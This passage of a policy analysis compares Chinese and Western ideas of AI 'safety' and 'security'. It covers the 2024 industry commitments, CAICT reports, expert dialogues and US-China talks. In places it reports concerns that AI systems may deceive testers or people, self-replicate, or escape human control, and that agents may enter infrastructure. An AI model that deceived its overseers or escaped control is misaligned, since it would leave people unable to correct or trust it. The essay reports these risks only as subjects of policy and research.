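These positions are less opposed than they sound. Sheehan and Singer mostly describe policy documents and companies' promises, Colville describes what the state enforces, and Tse describes what experts believe. Sheehan and Singer themselves call control of political content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules and don't expect that to change. Colville wants scientists and officials to keep discussing catastrophic risks with China. But the two sides do disagree about what Chinese companies mean when they promise anquan,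 and both cite the same set of commitments from December 2024.

### What 17 companies promised

CAICT drafted the commitments and released them through the industry alliance AIIA. The first 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and a subsidiary of ByteDance. Moonshot was not among them. In the English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies make six promises:

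1. Set up a safety team under a named leader and manage risks throughout a model's life.
2. Have red teams test each model before release or an update.
3. Protect training data from poisoning, and users' data from theft and leaks.
4. Monitor and test the hardware and software that AI systems run on, and prepare for emergencies.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
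6. Study risks at the frontier, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

By the tests of direction and intent, the third and fourth promises are mostly about security, the sixth is mostly about safety, and the others cover both.

None of the six mentions socialist core values or forbidden political content. The English text includes a promise to prevent "unauthorized outputs", which could be mistaken for censorship. The clearer Chinese wording, which Secrss (2025) reprinted with a later version, refers to business secrets, private information and users' uploaded files, which a model must not divulge.

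Colville therefore seems to be wrong about what this document means. Colville argues that the content standard for chatbots is probably a fair guide to what the companies meant by "AI safety and security", because ten of the 17 helped draft that standard. The overlap shows that the same companies work on both subjects, but they could easily do so without confusing the two.

Singer also overstates the similarity in one respect. Singer compares the Chinese commitments with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from around the world signed in Seoul in May 2024, and writes that both promise red-teaming to identify severe threats. But the Chinese commitments call for testing focused on large models' understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on their performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law, without mentioning weapons or hacking.

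Singer identifies the most important difference. The Seoul signatories promised to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed them, while the Chinese companies promised only "realistic safety risk baselines", which each can define for itself. Singer suggests that Beijing may have thought red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted to show support for AI.

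The English version of the commitments translates a single Chinese word as "safety", "security" or both. CAICT changed some of these translations when it revised the commitments in July 2025, although the Chinese wording of the first five stayed the same.

| Chinese | English, December 2024 | English, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全承诺 (the title) | AI Safety Commitments | AI Security and Safety Commitments |
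| 安全团队 | safety teams | security and safety teams |
| 模型安全测试 | safety and security testing | security and safety testing |
| 安全性和可靠性测试 | safety and reliability evaluations | safety and reliability evaluations |
| 数据安全 | data security | data security |
| 基础设施安全 | infrastructure security | infrastructure security |

The translators had no trouble with terms for data and infrastructure, where an attacker is the obvious worry, and they used "safety" for the reliability of models. They hesitated over terms that cover all of these areas, such as the team's name. In one place they translated "anquan governance" as "safety, security and governance", which reads as three separate things.

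The Chinese and English versions of the revised text also address different readers. In the Chinese introduction, the signatories hope to gain society's trust, while in the English one they hope to gain the international community's trust. This suggests the English version is partly diplomacy, though the promises in both are nearly identical.

### What the companies have reported since

CAICT and other members of CnAISDA presented the revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It adds a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and changes the sixth, which now covers the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. Concordia AI thinks this puts slightly more emphasis on frontier safety, but notes that CAICT removed the references to agents and robots. CAICT also removed the phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the original came to mentioning loss of control.

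Five more companies had signed by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and QiAnXin. None of them is known mainly for developing large models.

In the same month, 18 companies reported on their work in six areas: risk management, model safety, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and frontier research. According to CAICT, the reports contained 43 typical practices, including ways of organising safety teams, setting risk baselines, red-teaming models and responding to emergencies. Concordia AI found the published summaries "relatively generic" and learned little from them about any one company. CAICT itself has proposed tests to verify companies' disclosures.

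AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* is more sceptical and notes that DeepSeek did not join the second round of commitments. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek changed its position, because research institutes presented the July text and Concordia AI describes the new signatories as joining the original 17. More seriously, the article finds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to set red lines, has fulfilled them. Only three of the original 17 had signed: Zhipu in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which quietly joined at the Paris summit in February 2025, as Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* reports.

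Companies outside China have similar problems. According to AI Frontiers, compliance with the Seoul commitments is patchy worldwide. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave some companies zero on one commitment and recommended that companies publish evidence outsiders can verify. Vague reporting is a reason to doubt all such promises, but it is weak evidence of a difference between Chinese and American companies.

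The Chinese commitments have not grown much since. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, and the industry's next well-publicised pact, in November, was about agents. Singer thought the commitments might lead to regulation, because an earlier AIIA pledge had helped shape China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But those rules covered what people see online, which the internet regulator already wanted to control. The mandatory standard on agents will be a better test of whether voluntary promises about other dangers become law.

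Shanghai AI Laboratory provides better evidence for Singer's argument than the companies do. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI that sets red lines and early warning signs for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human control. The researchers then tested 18 models against it using Inspect, software from the British government's AI institute. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign of convergence with British and American work. Chinese developers don't have to follow the framework, though.

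This evidence suggests that Chinese and foreign developers make similar promises, and that some Chinese researchers run similar tests. It doesn't establish that the companies have adopted similar safeguards in practice.

### Colville's and Tse's evidence

Colville's point about enforcement is better supported. A company can sign the commitments and do very little, but it must complete the filing process, including content tests, before it can offer the public a chatbot. Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but also promoted official initiatives. This was only one question, but the larger studies of political refusals found the same tendency.

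Zhipu is evidence for both sides. It was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, and it regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings. Yet when Colville asked its model about Taiwan's democratisation, the model denied that any such process existed. A company can evidently take part in foreign safety work and still follow the Party line at home.

Colville also argues that such control is itself a danger. Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist, counts authoritarian governments' possible use of AI to shape public opinion among its catastrophic risks. On that view, AI safety should try to prevent content control. Under the narrower definition, which concerns harm from a system's own failures, a censored chatbot is not a safety failure because it is working as its regulator intended. If the first view is right, the Chinese and foreign agendas conflict, rather than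 merely having different priorities.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, support Tse's claim that the experts agree. In July 2025 leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement in Shanghai warning that future AI systems may deceive people and escape control. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, the participants turned to cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. The scientists had moved from what is usually called a safety problem in English to what is usually called a security problem, with no apparent difficulty.

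The concern also extends beyond the scientists who usually sign such statements. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI that controls its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Concordia AI had not previously seen Zheng speak publicly on the safety of the most advanced models.

Still, the people at these dialogues are mostly there because they already worry about AI, and Tse signed the Shanghai statement. A survey of ordinary Chinese and American researchers would be better evidence. Tse's qualification about priorities also matters a lot. Two governments can agree on a list of ten dangers, but if one tests for the first and the other for the tenth, their companies will do quite different work. CAICT has rated loss of control a medium-low priority, and the security minister left it out of a list of six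 threats.

### What one word changes

Chinese uses one word, anquan, for both safety and security, which could help safety researchers. An office that already deals with network anquan can take on loss of control without asking for a new mandate, because the new subject sounds like part of the old one. Something like this happened at TC260, a cybersecurity committee that now writes about models that deceive their testers. CAC's policy on agents also lists data poisoning and loss of control together.

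It is hard to show that China treats AI safety and security together because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests advanced models, even though English has separate words. AI agents would probably have led people to combine the two subjects in any language.

There is somewhat better evidence that the word can hide differences. In a passage of its January 2026 report on anquan testing, CAICT describes tests of content, giving AIIA's benchmark as the example, and then tests for dangerous capabilities, giving Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the American evaluator METR as examples. CAICT labels the first kind "content anquan", so a Chinese reader can see the difference, but a foreigner who only counted Chinese and American "safety tests" would miss it.

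The phrase "red line" causes a similar problem. CAICT uses it in that passage to mean the limits that content must stay within to comply with the rules. In the Seoul commitments and the Shanghai laboratory's framework, a red line is a level of danger that a model must not reach. Officials from two countries could both support red lines for AI and mean different things.

A vague instruction can also be easier to satisfy. When the Party's leaders called for AI anquan supervision in July 2024, many observers expected a Chinese institute that would test advanced models, according to AI Frontiers. CnAISDA turned out to be mainly a platform for talking to foreigners. CAC could reasonably say that it already supervised AI anquan by reviewing chatbots. No official is known to have made that argument, so this is only a possible drawback of the ambiguity.

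### A change of name that disappears in Chinese

In its January 2026 report, CAICT notes that the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has to print the new name in English to show the change, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and both names would normally be translated as 人工智能安全研究所.

CAICT interprets the change as a move from broad risks to practical applications. It says much the same about the Paris summit, whose French hosts replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Both examples fit CAICT's argument that governments everywhere have moved from general fears to industry's problems. That conclusion suits CAICT, which is an institute under an industry ministry.

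The American change was bigger. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. CAICT describes the new centre as the government's main point of contact with industry for testing and joint research. It discusses the change in a section on American deregulation but gives no opinion on the loss of "safety". Concordia AI avoids choosing between the two words by writing "AI Safety/Security Institutes".

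Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published that February, reported that some Western specialists took the new names as a sign of a narrow focus on security, which they feared would leave out bias and other ethical concerns. Chris Sestito, the head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that people would come to see safety as a form of censorship. The British institute has nevertheless kept testing the most advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Kimi K3. CAICT is right that the institute's emphasis changed, but "practical applications" describes that testing poorly.

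The renamings also make it harder to say what China's agenda should be compared with. CAICT revised the English title of its commitments to put "security" before "safety" five months after the British change. It gave no reason, but it may have been following the trend.

### Talks with other governments

Chinese representatives have attended every global AI summit since the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* reports that a vice minister of science and technology led the delegation there, and that China signed the final declaration despite fierce opposition to its presence. Broad language makes such agreements easier to reach. In February 2026 the United States and China were among 86 countries that endorsed "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" in New Delhi, but their declaration contained no concrete commitments, according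 to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. This was the two governments' most definite early agreement on AI, and both could accept it without settling whether it was a matter of safety or security.

Donald Trump and Xi also avoided the question when they met in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the agreement, and neither passage contains "safety" or "security". The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese version calls it AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish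 AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

Xi sounds more like American safety researchers than Trump does on the dangers of AI, which complicates any simple contrast between Western safety and Chinese control. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* notes that Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity. Earlier that month, Trump had compared warnings of such a threat to a "global warming scam", according to PTI.

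The word "incident" now needs a definition. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether it means a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives a harder example, in which AI agents get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and neither government knows how to assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. A useful channel between the two governments would have to accept reports before anyone knew whether an attacker or the agent itself was the cause.

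Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state media account, says that the Chinese and US governments must first agree on what counts as a "major risk" and a "serious loss of control". They would then need rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. Its main examples are models that escape or go out of control. This focus is encouraging because China's domestic guidelines also treat a serious violation of socialist core values as an incident. American officials would probably not want reports of such violations, and there is no sign that Beijing has proposed sharing them.

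Distrust is probably a bigger obstacle than vocabulary. After the summit, Trump said the United States was well ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In March 2025, the US government had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid scientific discussions, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage them.

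The dialogue is also led by economic officials rather than by either country's safety or security specialists. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September, and that officials prepared the next round, set for 27 November, through the two countries' trade talks.

Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?"), similarly proposes discussing what developers must do before releasing a system. The two sides could again mean different things by safety, because the pre-release tests that China enforces are mostly about content, while the Americans would presumably want to discuss hacking and biological weapons. The talks would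 be more useful if the Chinese side brought the Shanghai laboratory's tests as well as CAC's question banks.
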